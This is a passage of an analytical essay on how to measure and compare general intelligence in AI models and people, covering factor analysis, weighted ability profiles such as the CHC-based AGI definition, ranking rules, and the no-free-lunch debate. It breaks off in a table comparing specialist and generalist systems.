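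These accounts make different predictions about new tests. If one ability produces all the scores, a model with a high factor score should also do well on an unfamiliar test. If the factor arises because the tests draw on overlapping sets of smaller abilities, the model should do well only when the new test draws on those abilities too. Finding that the factor explains a high share of the variance on existing benchmarks doesn't show which account is right, because those benchmarks are only a selection of possible tests.

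Changing the selection of tests can change what the general factor measures. Suppose mathematics tests correlate with one another at 0.8, as do language tests, and a mathematics test correlates with a language test at 0.3. With three mathematics tests and one language test, the first component accounts for 69% of the variance and gives mathematics 85% of the weight. With one mathematics test and three language tests, it accounts for the same share of the variance but gives language 85% of the weight. A model that is good at mathematics and poor at language could rank high on the first general factor and low on the second. The weights therefore still depend on a choice, because factor analysis derives them from the tests somebody selected.

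The close agreement between versions of *g* from different sets of human tests is good evidence that the danger is small when both sets are broad. None of these studies of AI models includes a comparably wide check. Krakauer reports a correlation of only 0.04 between a coding benchmark and one of difficult general knowledge. If any test at all were allowed, there would be no positive manifold, because reversing a test's scoring, so that failure earns points, turns every positive correlation with another test into an equally large negative one. The set of all conceivable problems, on which all agents tie under equal weights, includes a reversed version of every test, and leaving those versions out is again a choice of weights.

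The models are a selection as well, because companies tend to publish the ones that did well internally. Statistical tests usually assume independent cases, but leaderboards contain many versions of the same model, and many models learn from much the same text. Zhu's 96 entries include one model at several reasoning settings. When he kept one entry per model, the first factor's share of common variance rose to 90%. Developers also try to improve on known benchmarks, which could make scores rise together even if the underlying abilities were largely unrelated.

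In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose giving up the hidden variable. They separate generality, doing well across many tasks, from realism, the belief that a property called intelligence explains the performance, and argue that evaluation needs only generality. This seems right for comparing models on known tasks, since averaging scores requires no theory of what caused them. But they define generality as average performance under a probability distribution over tasks, so someone still has to decide how much each task counts.

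### People and models on one scale

A general factor describes differences within a population. A score of zero means the average person in a factor analysis of people and the average model in a factor analysis of models, so neither analysis shows which average is higher.

Comparing the two groups requires tests with what psychologists call measurement invariance. People at the same level of the factor must have the same expected score on each test, whichever group they belong to. Each test must therefore have the same loading in both groups and the same expected score when the factor is zero.

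Suppose two tests depend on a single factor f, in both people and models, with no luck or specific ability involved.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 10 + 5f | 20 + 5f |
| Models | 40 + 5f | 5 + 5f |

In each group, one factor explains all the variation in scores and ranks all members perfectly. But an average model scores 40 on the first test and 5 on the second. Its first score matches that of a person at f = 6, far above the human average, while its second matches that of a person at f = −3, far below it. Although the two general factors have the same loadings, they give no common scale because the second test is hard for models but not for people.

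Real tests have the same problem. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* adds human results to the index and observes that some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for models, so no single order of difficulty suits both. It therefore gives each test-taker four abilities instead of one, a step towards replacing a single score with a profile of separate abilities.

Haznitrama and colleagues compared people and models more closely. One of their tests asks the test-taker to find tokens hidden in boxes without reopening boxes needlessly. Eleven people scored 0.90 on average from memory and 0.98 with a record of their moves, so their difficulty was remembering. The models always had the record, yet several scored near zero on the harder picture version. GPT-5 scored 0.63 on that version, and 0.99 when a text description accompanied the picture. On a test of abstract patterns, nine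 people got about 44% right when the patterns were written symbols, while people in an earlier study got 81% right with drawings. The models did better with the symbols.

Haznitrama and colleagues also measured whether the parts of the tests that were hard for people were hard for each of ten models. For eight of the models, the correlation was close to zero or negative. Such models can score lower than people on one version of a test and higher on another version that is supposed to measure the same ability. For GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the correlations were 0.72 and 0.79, about as high as those between people. These figures are rough because there were so few people and models, but they suggest that the mismatch may be smaller in stronger models. Even a high correlation is not enough for a common scale, because in the table above a test could be harder for both groups and still be much harder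 for one of them.

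## Profiles of abilities and how to combine them

One can compare minds by scoring each ability separately, which gives each mind a list of scores, or profile, instead of a single number. A profile can show that a model does better than people at one thing and worse at another, which a general factor hides. But someone has to decide which abilities to list, and anyone who wants to know which mind is more intelligent still has to combine the scores.

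### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model

The most widely used list of human abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. It rests on about a century of factor analysis, in which researchers gave people many tests, looked for groups of tests on which the same people did well, and treated each group as an ability. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), the psychologist Kevin McGrew's version of Carroll's three-level structure has 16 broad abilities and more than 80 narrow ones. The broad abilities include fluid reasoning, short-term memory, visual processing and smell.

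Most major intelligence tests that psychologists give to people individually now follow this model. That is good evidence about how abilities group in people, but it doesn't show that they group the same way in machines, because the groups come from correlations between people's scores.

### Ten domains at 10% each

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, including McGrew, use the model to define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a ...". They leave out six of McGrew's broad abilities as physical or sensory, form ten domains from the rest, and give each domain 10% of the total score. Each domain's share is divided among narrower abilities. In reasoning, for instance, induction counts for 4 points, deduction and theory of mind (working out what other people believe) for 2 each, and planning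 and adaptation for 1 each.

The tasks resemble those in human tests, such as putting nonsense words in alphabetical order, finding a path through a maze, or recalling a story from the day before. The definition specifies kinds of task instead of a fixed set of questions, so assessors have to judge whether a system can do each one. The table gives the published scores, out of 10 for each domain.

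| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5 does better than GPT-4 in seven domains and equally well in the other three. It therefore dominates GPT-4 on this list, and no choice of weights for the domains could put GPT-4 ahead.

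How GPT-5 compares with people is less clear, because Hendrycks and colleagues report no human scores. A score of 100% means mastery of everything on the list, which they distinguish from having a college degree. Someone who remembers yesterday's conversation but has forgotten calculus would beat GPT-5 in one domain and probably lose to it in another.

The project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still lists only these two models. Companies have since released much stronger ones, so 57% is not an estimate for the best current systems.

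### How much the total depends on the weights

Hendrycks and colleagues say that their weights are only one of many reasonable choices and that the total could be misleading. A system could score 90% with no long-term memory storage, a condition they compare to amnesia. They recommend reporting the profile as well as the total. Reynolds (2025) similarly objects in *From Checklists to Clusters* that, under equal weights, a score of 90% on speed adds nine points to the total even if the system can't retain anything new.

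Other researchers choose and weight abilities differently. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, consider working memory and processing speed not very informative about AI systems, though these make up a fifth of Hendrycks and colleagues' total. McGrew's list counts long-term storage and retrieval as one ability, not two. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also draws on the CHC model but gives half the weight to sensory and motor ability, which Hendrycks and colleagues mostly exclude.

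Someone could also reject adding up the scores, since a sum lets strengths make up for weaknesses. That doesn't fit well with Hendrycks and colleagues' own comparison of a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes another way to combine the same ten scores. A simple alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. The table applies these choices to the published scores.

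| Way of combining the scores | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, as published | 27% | 57% |
| Without working memory and speed | 27.5% | 62.5% |
| Storage and retrieval merged into one domain | 28% | 61% |
| Six more abilities at equal weight, with scores of zero | 17% | 36% |
| Half the weight on sensory and motor ability, with a score of zero | 13.5% | 28.5% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 0% |

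GPT-4 never scores higher than GPT-5, but GPT-5's distance from 100% ranges from 37.5 to 100 points depending on how the abilities are combined. The 57% score therefore doesn't mean that GPT-5 was a little more than halfway to human intelligence. The geometric mean corrects for the missing memory but creates a worse problem, because the two models tie even though GPT-5 does at least as well as GPT-4 on every ability and better on some.

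Basing the list on the CHC model has one important advantage. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the domains come from earlier theory, so nobody can quietly narrow the list after seeing which tests a system passes. But the paper distinguishes the model's origin from later decisions about how to adapt the tests for machines and weight them. A century of research on people supports the list of abilities much better than it supports a weight of 10% for each.

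### Measuring every ability against people

Google DeepMind's framework does not add up the abilities. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues list ten faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition. They treat speed separately because it depends partly on hardware. Shane Legg, who proposed universal intelligence with Hutter, is a co-author.

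One proposal is to give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. A system's score on each of ten faculties is the percentage of people it outperforms. The next step is to check whether the system is above the median on all ten, or at the 99th percentile on all ten, so a very high score in reasoning can't make up for a low one in memory.

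Most people would fail this test, though it may sound like a test of average human ability. If people's scores on the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. If the scores correlated at 0.6 and followed bell curves, about 13% of people would be. Passing the test would be informative, but failing it wouldn't show that a system is less intelligent than a typical person.

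The profiles in the framework are hypothetical because many of the tests don't exist yet. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public competition to build them. Burnell and colleagues say existing tests leave large gaps in attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. They also acknowledge that AI systems may have abilities people lack, which a list based on human psychology would miss.

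### Rating tasks and models on the same scales

A percentile depends on who else took the test. Zhou and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) instead rate how much of each ability a question requires, using 18 scales that run from 0 (not needed) to 5 and above. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a question is and how much work it involves. For example, a question might ask where someone will look for a marble that another person has secretly moved. It may be at level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

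GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks by following written instructions. Five people also rated a sample and agreed on a level for each question, and the model's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.86 on average. Zhou and colleagues then gave the questions to 15 language models and worked out each model's abilities in three steps:

1. For each scale, keep only the questions on which no other demand is higher than the one on that scale.
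2. Calculate how often the model succeeds at each level of demand, and fit a falling curve to the results.
3. Take as the model's ability the level at which the curve passes 50%.

Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science by this method. Its average on the relevant questions is 62%, but that would fall below 40% if the test contained far more questions at level 5. Its ability would stay at 4.3 because its success rate at each level wouldn't change. Adding other models to the study wouldn't change its ability either, but could change a general factor.

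Comparing a system's ability ratings with a task's demand ratings can explain a failure. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system will probably fail because its second ability is lower than the task demands, and its surplus in the third doesn't help.

To predict success on individual questions, they trained a separate program for each model on the questions' demand levels and the model's past results. They measured each program's accuracy by AUROC, the chance that, given one question the model answered correctly and one it didn't, the program assigned a higher probability of success to the first. Guessing scores 0.5, and so does a prediction based only on the model's average. The program scored 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks left out of its training, and 0.75 on whole benchmarks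 left out. They also trained a language model to make the same predictions from the text of the questions. It matched the program on familiar tasks, but scored 0.79 on new tasks and fell much further on new benchmarks.

This is strong evidence that the demand ratings capture something general about questions. The evidence for the ability profiles is less direct, because the program learned from past results and didn't use the 18 ability scores. A version with only six scales predicted about as well, so the full list may be longer than prediction requires. All the questions were text, and few tested spatial reasoning or social understanding.

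The profiles don't give a single ranking of the 15 models. The oldest models are low on every scale and OpenAI's o1 is generally near the top, but in many pairs of models in between, each scores higher than the other on some scales. Larger models tend to know more, while models that reason at length before answering do better at logic, mathematics and understanding other minds, even when they are fairly small. Someone choosing a model for a specific task may not need to decide which is more intelligent overall, because the task's demands determine which abilities are relevant.

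Dhar and colleagues point out that, even within one ability, two systems can have the same average performance although one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. They propose a measure of generality that is higher when a system's successes cluster more tightly along the scale of difficulty. But under their formula, a system that solves everything up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder has a generality of about 3.5, while one that solves everything up to difficulty 4 has about 0.43, even though the second can do everything the first can and more. Such a measure therefore needs to be used alongside a measure of ability.

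### Jagged intelligence

In 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy used the term "jagged intelligence" to describe how language models can solve very hard problems yet fail at some that people find easy. For example, a model may do college-level mathematics but make mistakes in basic arithmetic. GPT-5's profile is jagged in this sense, with full marks in mathematics and none in memory storage.

Some of the most obvious gaps have narrowed quickly. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar game-like puzzles that come without instructions. When it appeared in March 2026, the leading models scored below 1% and people scored 100%, according to Harvey's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* (2026). By September, Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard harness, the software that connects a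 model to the test. It scored 99.9% with a harness that uses special features from OpenAI. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* adds that once leading models understand how a puzzle works, they generally solve it about as efficiently as people do.

This is a large change in six months, but ARC-AGI-3 is a single benchmark, and it attracted attention because models did so badly on it. The gap was almost as large as possible at the start, so it could hardly have widened. Progress on it shows that developers can close a gap once they know about it, but not how many other gaps remain. The size of the remaining gap also depends on what counts as part of the system, as the difference between the two harnesses shows. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing whole systems, including their tools, but admit that this is like calling a person more intelligent for having a calculator.

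Whether a profile has become less jagged also depends on how one measures jaggedness. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the gap between the best and worst domains grew from 80 to 100 percentage points, and the standard deviation, a measure of how far scores typically lie from their average, rose from 27 to 31 points. But the average rose from 27% to 57%, so the standard deviation fell by almost half relative to the average. Settling the question for 2026 would require complete profiles of successive models on the same tests. Burnell and colleagues propose collecting such profiles but report none, and in March 2026 they still described AI capabilities as jagged.

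How jagged a profile looks also depends on whose average sets the scale. If the average person defines the middle of every scale, the average person's profile is flat by definition. In the earlier example with two tests, an average model performed like a person six units above the human average on one test and three units below it on the other. If models set the scale, an average person is six units below the average model on the first test and three above it on the second, so people look just as jagged. Jaggedness is therefore a difference between the profiles of two kinds of mind, and doesn't show that either lacks general intelligence.

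### From several tests to one order

Majority voting can rank systems with different profiles without comparing the sizes of their scores, by placing one system above another if it does better on most tests. But this can produce a cycle, as it did with agents D, E and F. They ranked D, E, F on the first task, E, F, D on the second and F, D, E on the third, so D beat E, E beat F and F beat D, each on two tasks out of three.

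We could instead award two points for first place, one for second and none for third. D, E and F would then get three points each and tie. With other results this method produces an order, but the order can depend on which other systems take the tests. Suppose three tests rank the systems X, Y and Z in that order, and two rank them Y, Z, X. Y has seven points, X has six and Z has two, so Y ranks first. If we remove Z, X ranks first because it beats Y on three of the five tests, although neither system has changed.

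By Arrow's theorem, no rule for combining rankings avoids all such problems. Suppose a rule always produces a ranking, places one system above another whenever every test does, and orders any two systems only by how the tests rank those two. If there are three or more systems and finitely many tests, the rule must let a single test decide the whole ranking. Majority voting doesn't always produce a ranking, and under the points system Z's withdrawal changed the order of X and Y.

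The theorem doesn't apply to averages, because they use the sizes of the scores, but the order then depends on the units, as it did for agents A and B. In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt (2024) treated tasks as voters and models as candidates, and studied seven benchmarks that combine scores and eleven that combine rankings. The more the order of the models varied from task to task within a benchmark, the more its overall ranking shifted after changes that shouldn't matter, such as adding an irrelevant model.

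This trade-off arises because the choice of rule matters more when tests disagree, and a wider range of tests usually brings more disagreement. If all the tests agree, nearly any rule gives the same ranking. Arrow's theorem doesn't show that real tests will often conflict, because it requires a rule that can handle every possible set of results. Cycles may be rare among models with a strong general factor, but a test of general intelligence should cover a wide range of abilities, which makes conflicts more likely.

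### Rankings that hold for a range of weights

People who disagree about exact weights may still agree on limits for them. They can then accept a ranking only if it holds for every weighting within those limits. If the limits allow every weighting, this amounts to ranking by dominance (apart from ties), which leaves many pairs unranked. If they allow only one weighting, it gives a total order. Limits between these extremes rank some pairs that dominance leaves unranked, without requiring people to agree on exact weights.

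Agents A and B had profiles of (0.9, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.6). If the first task carries weight w, B's lead is

0.6 − [0.9w + 0.2(1 − w)] = 0.4 − 0.7w.

Suppose everyone agrees that the first task should carry at most half the weight. B's lead falls linearly from 0.4 when w is 0 to 0.05 when w is 1/2, so it is positive throughout that range. B therefore ranks above A for everyone who accepts the limit, even if one person gives the first task a weight of 10% and another gives it 45%.

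Now suppose people agree only that neither task should count more than twice as much as the other. The weight w can then be anything from 1/3 to 2/3. B leads by about 0.17 at one end and trails by about 0.07 at the other, so the two agents remain unranked.

The same method works with more abilities. The lead is still a weighted sum, so checking the most extreme weightings that the limits allow is enough. Suppose each of Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains must carry between 5% and 20% of the weight. GPT-5's total can then range from 41% to 75.5%, and GPT-4's from 13.5% to 42.5%. The slight overlap between these ranges doesn't make the models incomparable, because a fair comparison uses the same weights for both. Any weights that give GPT-4 its maximum of 42.5% give GPT-5 at least 68%.

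The same limits show which comparisons with GPT-5 need more agreement on the weights. A system that scored 80% in every domain would total 80% under any weights and rank above GPT-5, while one that scored 40% in every domain would rank below it. A system that scored 60% in every domain would be unranked relative to GPT-5, whose total is above 60% if knowledge and mathematics count heavily and below 60% if memory does.

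This rule can't produce a cycle, because if X beats Y and Y beats Z under every permitted weighting, then X also beats Z under every permitted weighting. The rule may leave some pairs unranked, and people must still agree on the list of abilities, the units of the scores and the limits on the weights. But a limit is often easier to defend than an exact weight. For example, it is much easier to explain why memory should count for something than why it should count for exactly 10% of intelligence.

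## The no free lunch argument in the dispute over general and superhuman AI

Some writers and researchers don't want better weights, because they think there is no general intelligence to rank. Several of them cite the no free lunch theorems as proof. Written out in full, their argument has six steps:

1. Averaged over all possible problems, no method does better than any other.
2. So a method that does well on some problems must do badly on others.
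3. A general intelligence would do well on all problems.
4. So no general intelligence is possible, and every mind is specialised, including the human mind.
5. An AI could be more intelligent than people overall only if it had more general intelligence than they do.
6. So superhuman AI is impossible, or the phrase has no meaning.

According to AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI risk, some people have inferred from the theorems that worries about artificial general intelligence (AGI) are overblown. But few people defend all six steps of the argument. Some who accept that every mind is specialised still expect AI to surpass people at everything.

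The first step is a theorem if all problems count equally. The second follows from it, but a method may do badly only on problems that nobody ever faces. For example, an agent that meets only the consistent two-step environments gains from switching after a failure and never loses by it. The third step requires a general intelligence to do well even at guessing coin tosses, a standard that hardly anyone has in mind.

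### Kelly and Chollet in 2017

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, argued for the last steps without using the theorem. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on The Technium, he calls "smarter than humans" meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. Nobody, he says, can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel remembers where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, and a calculator is better at arithmetic than anyone. He expects AI systems to exceed people in many dimensions, but no single system to do everything better. He cites the engineering maxim that every design involves trade-offs, and concludes that a "do everything" mind will lose to specialists at each task.

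A total order is hard to justify when there are many dimensions, but some comparisons still make sense. If a system did better than people in every dimension, "smarter than humans" would have a clear meaning however the dimensions were weighted. So Kelly's case depends on trade-offs that would prevent such a system. Two designs with the same budget do involve trade-offs, but a present-day laptop is faster and lighter than one from 1995 and also stores more.

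Kelly's best evidence is that after 200 years of industry, no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. But a computer, unlike a crane, can take on different tasks by running different programs. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, calls the arguments in his essay unconvincing, while the newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective calls his objections sensible.

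François Chollet, who created the neural network library Keras, relied on the no free lunch theorem in his essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, which critics at the time cited as *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. The essay argues against the idea that an AI slightly better than people would design a better one, and so on in an accelerating loop. Chollet wrote that there is no such thing as general intelligence, and that we know this from the theorem, because no algorithm can beat random chance across all possible problems. He concluded that intelligence makes sense only in relation to a specific problem, and that humans are specialised in being human just as octopuses are specialised in being octopuses.

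The essay annoyed the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. He called the theorem the trivial statement that nothing beats brute-force search on random problems, and thought that citing it to establish the limits of AI was a bad sign.

### Yudkowsky's order of generality

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a longer answer in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He accepts the theorem but denies that it matters, because we live in one highly structured world and not in an average over all possible worlds. People can walk on the Moon, although evolution never prepared them for it, because the Moon has enough in common with the Earth. For example, past measurements of an electron's charge still predict the next one there. He argues that people would fail in a universe where the past could not be used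 to predict the future, but that no AI will ever have to work in one.

Yudkowsky then shows how some methods can be more general than others, using rules that predict coin flips. The narrowest rule always gives heads a probability of 0.73. Laplace's rule of succession learns the frequency instead. After M heads and N tails, it gives heads a probability of

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

A person is more general than Laplace's rule, because a person also notices repeating patterns such as heads, tails, tails. Laplace's rule cannot learn this pattern and ends up giving heads a probability of about 1/3 on every flip. Solomonoff's predictor ranks highest, because it can learn any pattern that a short program produces.

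We can check this order by giving each rule a penalty of log₂(1/p) bits per flip, where p is the probability it gave to the outcome. A simple pattern-spotter stands in for a person. It puts half its initial weight on Laplace's rule and divides the other half equally among the eight patterns that repeat every three flips. The table shows the total penalties over 1,000 flips. The first three sequences have no repeating pattern.

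| Sequence | Always 0.73 | Laplace's rule | Pattern-spotter | Always 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 730 heads | 841 | 846 | 847 | 1,000 |
| 70 heads | 1,789 | 372 | 373 | 1,000 |
| 500 heads | 1,172 | 1,005 | 1,006 | 1,000 |
| Heads, tails, tails, repeated | 1,410 | 924 | 4 | 1,000 |

No rule in the table dominates another. The narrowest rule has the lowest penalty on the first sequence because its built-in guess happens to be right, but its penalty is only 5 bits lower than that of Laplace's rule there and more than 1,400 bits higher on the second. The pattern-spotter's penalty is never more than one bit higher than that of Laplace's rule, and it is about 920 bits lower on the last sequence. If all 2^1000 possible sequences counted equally, the rule that always predicts 0.5 would have the lowest average penalty.

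The comparison convincingly answers the claim that no method can be more general than another. It shows that a method can lose very little in some cases and gain a great deal in others, so it would rank first under a wide range of weightings. Yudkowsky calls the order informal and limits it to environments "of the sort that the real world is liable to generate", which is a choice of weights. The order also ranks predictors rather than agents, and an agent whose early mistakes are permanent can lose far more than a few bits while it learns.

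Yudkowsky also asks why Chollet's argument doesn't prove that people can't be much more capable than chimpanzees. The theorem applies equally to every species, so if it showed that no AI could greatly surpass people, it would also show that people can't greatly surpass chimpanzees. People clearly do, for example by building rockets. This objection defeats any argument that infers a limit on AI from the theorem alone, but it doesn't show that an AI will surpass people by as much as people surpass chimpanzees.

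Chollet also made an argument that doesn't depend on averages. He imagined a newborn human brain in the body of an octopus at the bottom of the sea, and doubted that it would learn to use its eight arms or survive for more than a few days. He thought human brains come with built-in expectations about having hands, a mouth and movable eyes.

Yudkowsky replies that built-in expectations can work in two ways. The part of the brain that controls movement might be like the rule that always gives a 0.73 chance of heads, which can never learn. Or it might be like a version of Laplace's rule that starts as if it had already seen 72 heads and 26 tails. This version also gives 0.73 at first, but if only 7% of later flips land heads, it gives about 0.13 after 1,000 flips and 0.08 after 10,000. Its initial expectations slow its learning but don't prevent it. No theorem settles which of these describes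 the human brain; that is a question for experiments. Yudkowsky adds that people at a console could probably learn to steer an octopus-like robot by thinking about it, as they learn to fly aeroplanes.

### Richards's narrower claim

In a 2022 podcast interview, the neuroscientist and AI researcher Blake Richards gave a more careful version of the argument. He said the theorem proves that nothing can be good at every possible task, but he acknowledged that these tasks include many bizarre ones that nobody cares about. He said there is no such mathematical proof for the tasks people do care about. He called humans a proof of concept for broad intelligence and thought that something more general than a human might be possible.

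He doubted that one system would ever predict how proteins fold, manage traffic, manufacture new materials and also chat about a family visit. He expected separate systems for science, robotics and conversation. His reason was empirical. Large language models transferred what they had learned to other language tasks very well, but he had seen no convincing demonstration that they could transfer it to every kind of task. He took the results of Gato, a DeepMind network that learned many kinds of task at once, as showing that training within one domain still helped more than training across all of them.

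Evidence of this kind could settle the matter, but evidence about the models of 2022 is a poor guide to what later models can do. Richards's examples also compare skills that have already been learned. A capable person who had to predict a protein's shape without knowing how would find a program that does it, or study the subject and try to write one. Finding or building the right tool takes similar skills whether the task involves proteins or traffic, so a system with those skills could do unrelated tasks without having learned each one in advance.

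### Chollet's way of measuring intelligence

Chollet later pointed out in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that the theorem gives equal weight to all problems, whereas the tasks that matter in our universe are a special selection. He asks how general intelligence is within a stated range, rather than denying that it can be general. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues quote his definition of intelligence as a measure of "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks" in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). The measure accounts for what the system knew beforehand, how much practice it had, and how far the task differs from that practice.

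In outline, each task in the chosen scope contributes

weight × skill × generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience),

and the system's intelligence is the average of these contributions. Generalisation difficulty is the part of the solution that practice doesn't directly supply. Suppose two programs reach the same full skill at a game with a difficulty of 0.5 and a weight of 1. Programmers built most of the solution into the first one, so it has a prior knowledge of 0.8 and needed only 0.1 of experience. The second started with 0.2 and needed 0.4. The first scores 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and the second scores 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. The second ranks higher because it had to learn more of the solution for itself.

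This removes an advantage that a plain test of skill gives to programs whose makers knew the questions. Chollet also proposed that tests that compare people and machines should assume only knowledge close to what people are born with, such as the ideas of an object, a goal, a small number and a simple shape. He built a set of visual puzzles on this basis, the first in the series that includes ARC-AGI-3.

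Specifying which tasks count, and how much, is the right response to the theorem, because the theorem then no longer applies. But Chollet's formula still contains a weight for each task, and it measures prior knowledge and difficulty by program length, so its results depend on the choice of reference machine. Chollet concedes that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense. Goldfeder and colleagues call that a contradiction in terms, but the ordinary use of "general" allows for limits, as in a general hospital that treats only people.

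### LeCun and Hassabis

The dispute became public again in December 2025. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was then leaving Meta, called the concept of general intelligence "complete BS" on a podcast. He said people are under the illusion that their own intelligence is general. He gave the example of chess, which people play terribly compared with machines because they can't hold enough possible moves in memory.

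Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, answered on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes his reply. Hassabis grants that any practical, finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from. But he says that in theory a general system can learn anything computable if it has enough time, memory and data, as could a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory. He considers both human brains and large AI models to be approximate Turing machines. Elon Musk agreed with him.

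They disagree less about what machines will be able to do. Fortune (2026) reported from Davos that January that both men doubted large language models were a path to human-level intelligence. In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun says he has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as people in all domains. He objects to the term AGI because people use it to mean human-level AI, which he does not consider general. So LeCun accepts the fourth step of the argument, that every mind is specialised, but rejects the conclusion that Kelly drew.

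The appeal to Turing machines is the weakest part of Hassabis's reply, because being able to run any program doesn't require intelligence. The language in Legg and Veness's test can express any program with only a handful of instructions, but nobody would call it intelligent. Kelly had already objected in 2017 that computers are equivalent in this sense only if they have unlimited time and memory.

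Running a program is also much easier than finding the right one. There are about 10³⁰ 100-bit programs, and a learner that checked a billion a second in no particular order could take 40 trillion years to check them all. It can find the right one sooner only by choosing which programs to try first, and the order it chooses will suit some tasks better than others.

Taken literally, the claim is also false for prediction, because Putnam showed that no computable predictor succeeds on every computable sequence. The claim does hold when the right rule is a program that gives each answer within a known time limit. A learner can then try programs in turn, discard each one that gives a wrong answer or takes too long, and eventually arrive at one that keeps working, though this too may take trillions of years.

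Human achievements are better evidence for Hassabis's position. Human brains evolved for hunting and gathering, yet people used them to invent chess, science and the Boeing 747. The skill of Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever, is remarkable for the same reason. These achievements suggest that the abilities evolution selected for carry over to tasks far outside the conditions in which they evolved.

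Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, reply that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, since it isn't hard to write a program that plays much better. This shows that people don't match machines at every task. But the program can only play chess, so the comparison isn't evidence that people lack breadth.

They argue more convincingly that people feel their intelligence is general because they can't see their own blind spots. If people write the tests, the tests will mostly cover what people can do or at least imagine doing, and a mind with different abilities would choose different tasks. Bats, for example, navigate by echolocation, which hardly any intelligence test gives credit for. Still, people know of many tasks they are bad at, including echolocation, and they have built machines for a good number of them.

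Goldfeder and colleagues also say, correctly, that a human brain can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of all possible functions. A mind with 10¹⁵ bits of memory can be in at most 2^(10^15) states, so it can store at most that many functions. There are 2^(2^50) functions that give a yes or no answer to every combination of 50 yes-or-no facts, and 2⁵⁰ is about 1.13 × 10¹⁵. The mind can therefore store fewer than one in 2^(100 trillion) of them. The same limit applies to any computer with that much memory, and almost all of the missing functions are patternless lists of answers that no one would want to learn. Judging a mind by the fraction of functions it can represent gives every function equal weight, which is the assumption that made the no free lunch argument fail.

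### Proteins, laundry and limited resources

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue, alongside the theorem, that a system with finite energy will get better results by concentrating it on a finite set of tasks than by spreading it over infinitely many, where each task's share approaches zero. They therefore expect an AI that folds both proteins and laundry to be worse at folding proteins than a specialist, and say that different AIs should do the two jobs.

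The argument from limited resources doesn't follow from the no free lunch theorems, which hold even for agents with unlimited computing power. It doesn't need them either, because resources are limited however we weight the problems. Whether the argument succeeds depends on how learning one task affects another.

The claim that each share approaches zero assumes that the system divides its energy about equally. It could instead give half to the first task, a quarter to the second and so on. Every task would then get something, though the tenth would get only 1/1,024. A system can also wait and learn a task when it comes up, as people do when they start a new job.

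A small model illustrates the case of a finite set of tasks. Suppose that a system's error on proteins is 1/√x after x units of useful training. Training on laundry may reduce this error (transfer), leave it unchanged, or increase it (interference). The table compares specialists with generalists that spend half their training on each task.

| System | Useful protein training | Error on proteins |
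|---|---|---|
| Specialist, 100 units | 100 | 10.0% |
| Generalist, 50 + 50 units, no transfer | 50 | 14.1% |
| Generalist, 50 + 50 units, laundry training half as useful | 75 | 11.5% |
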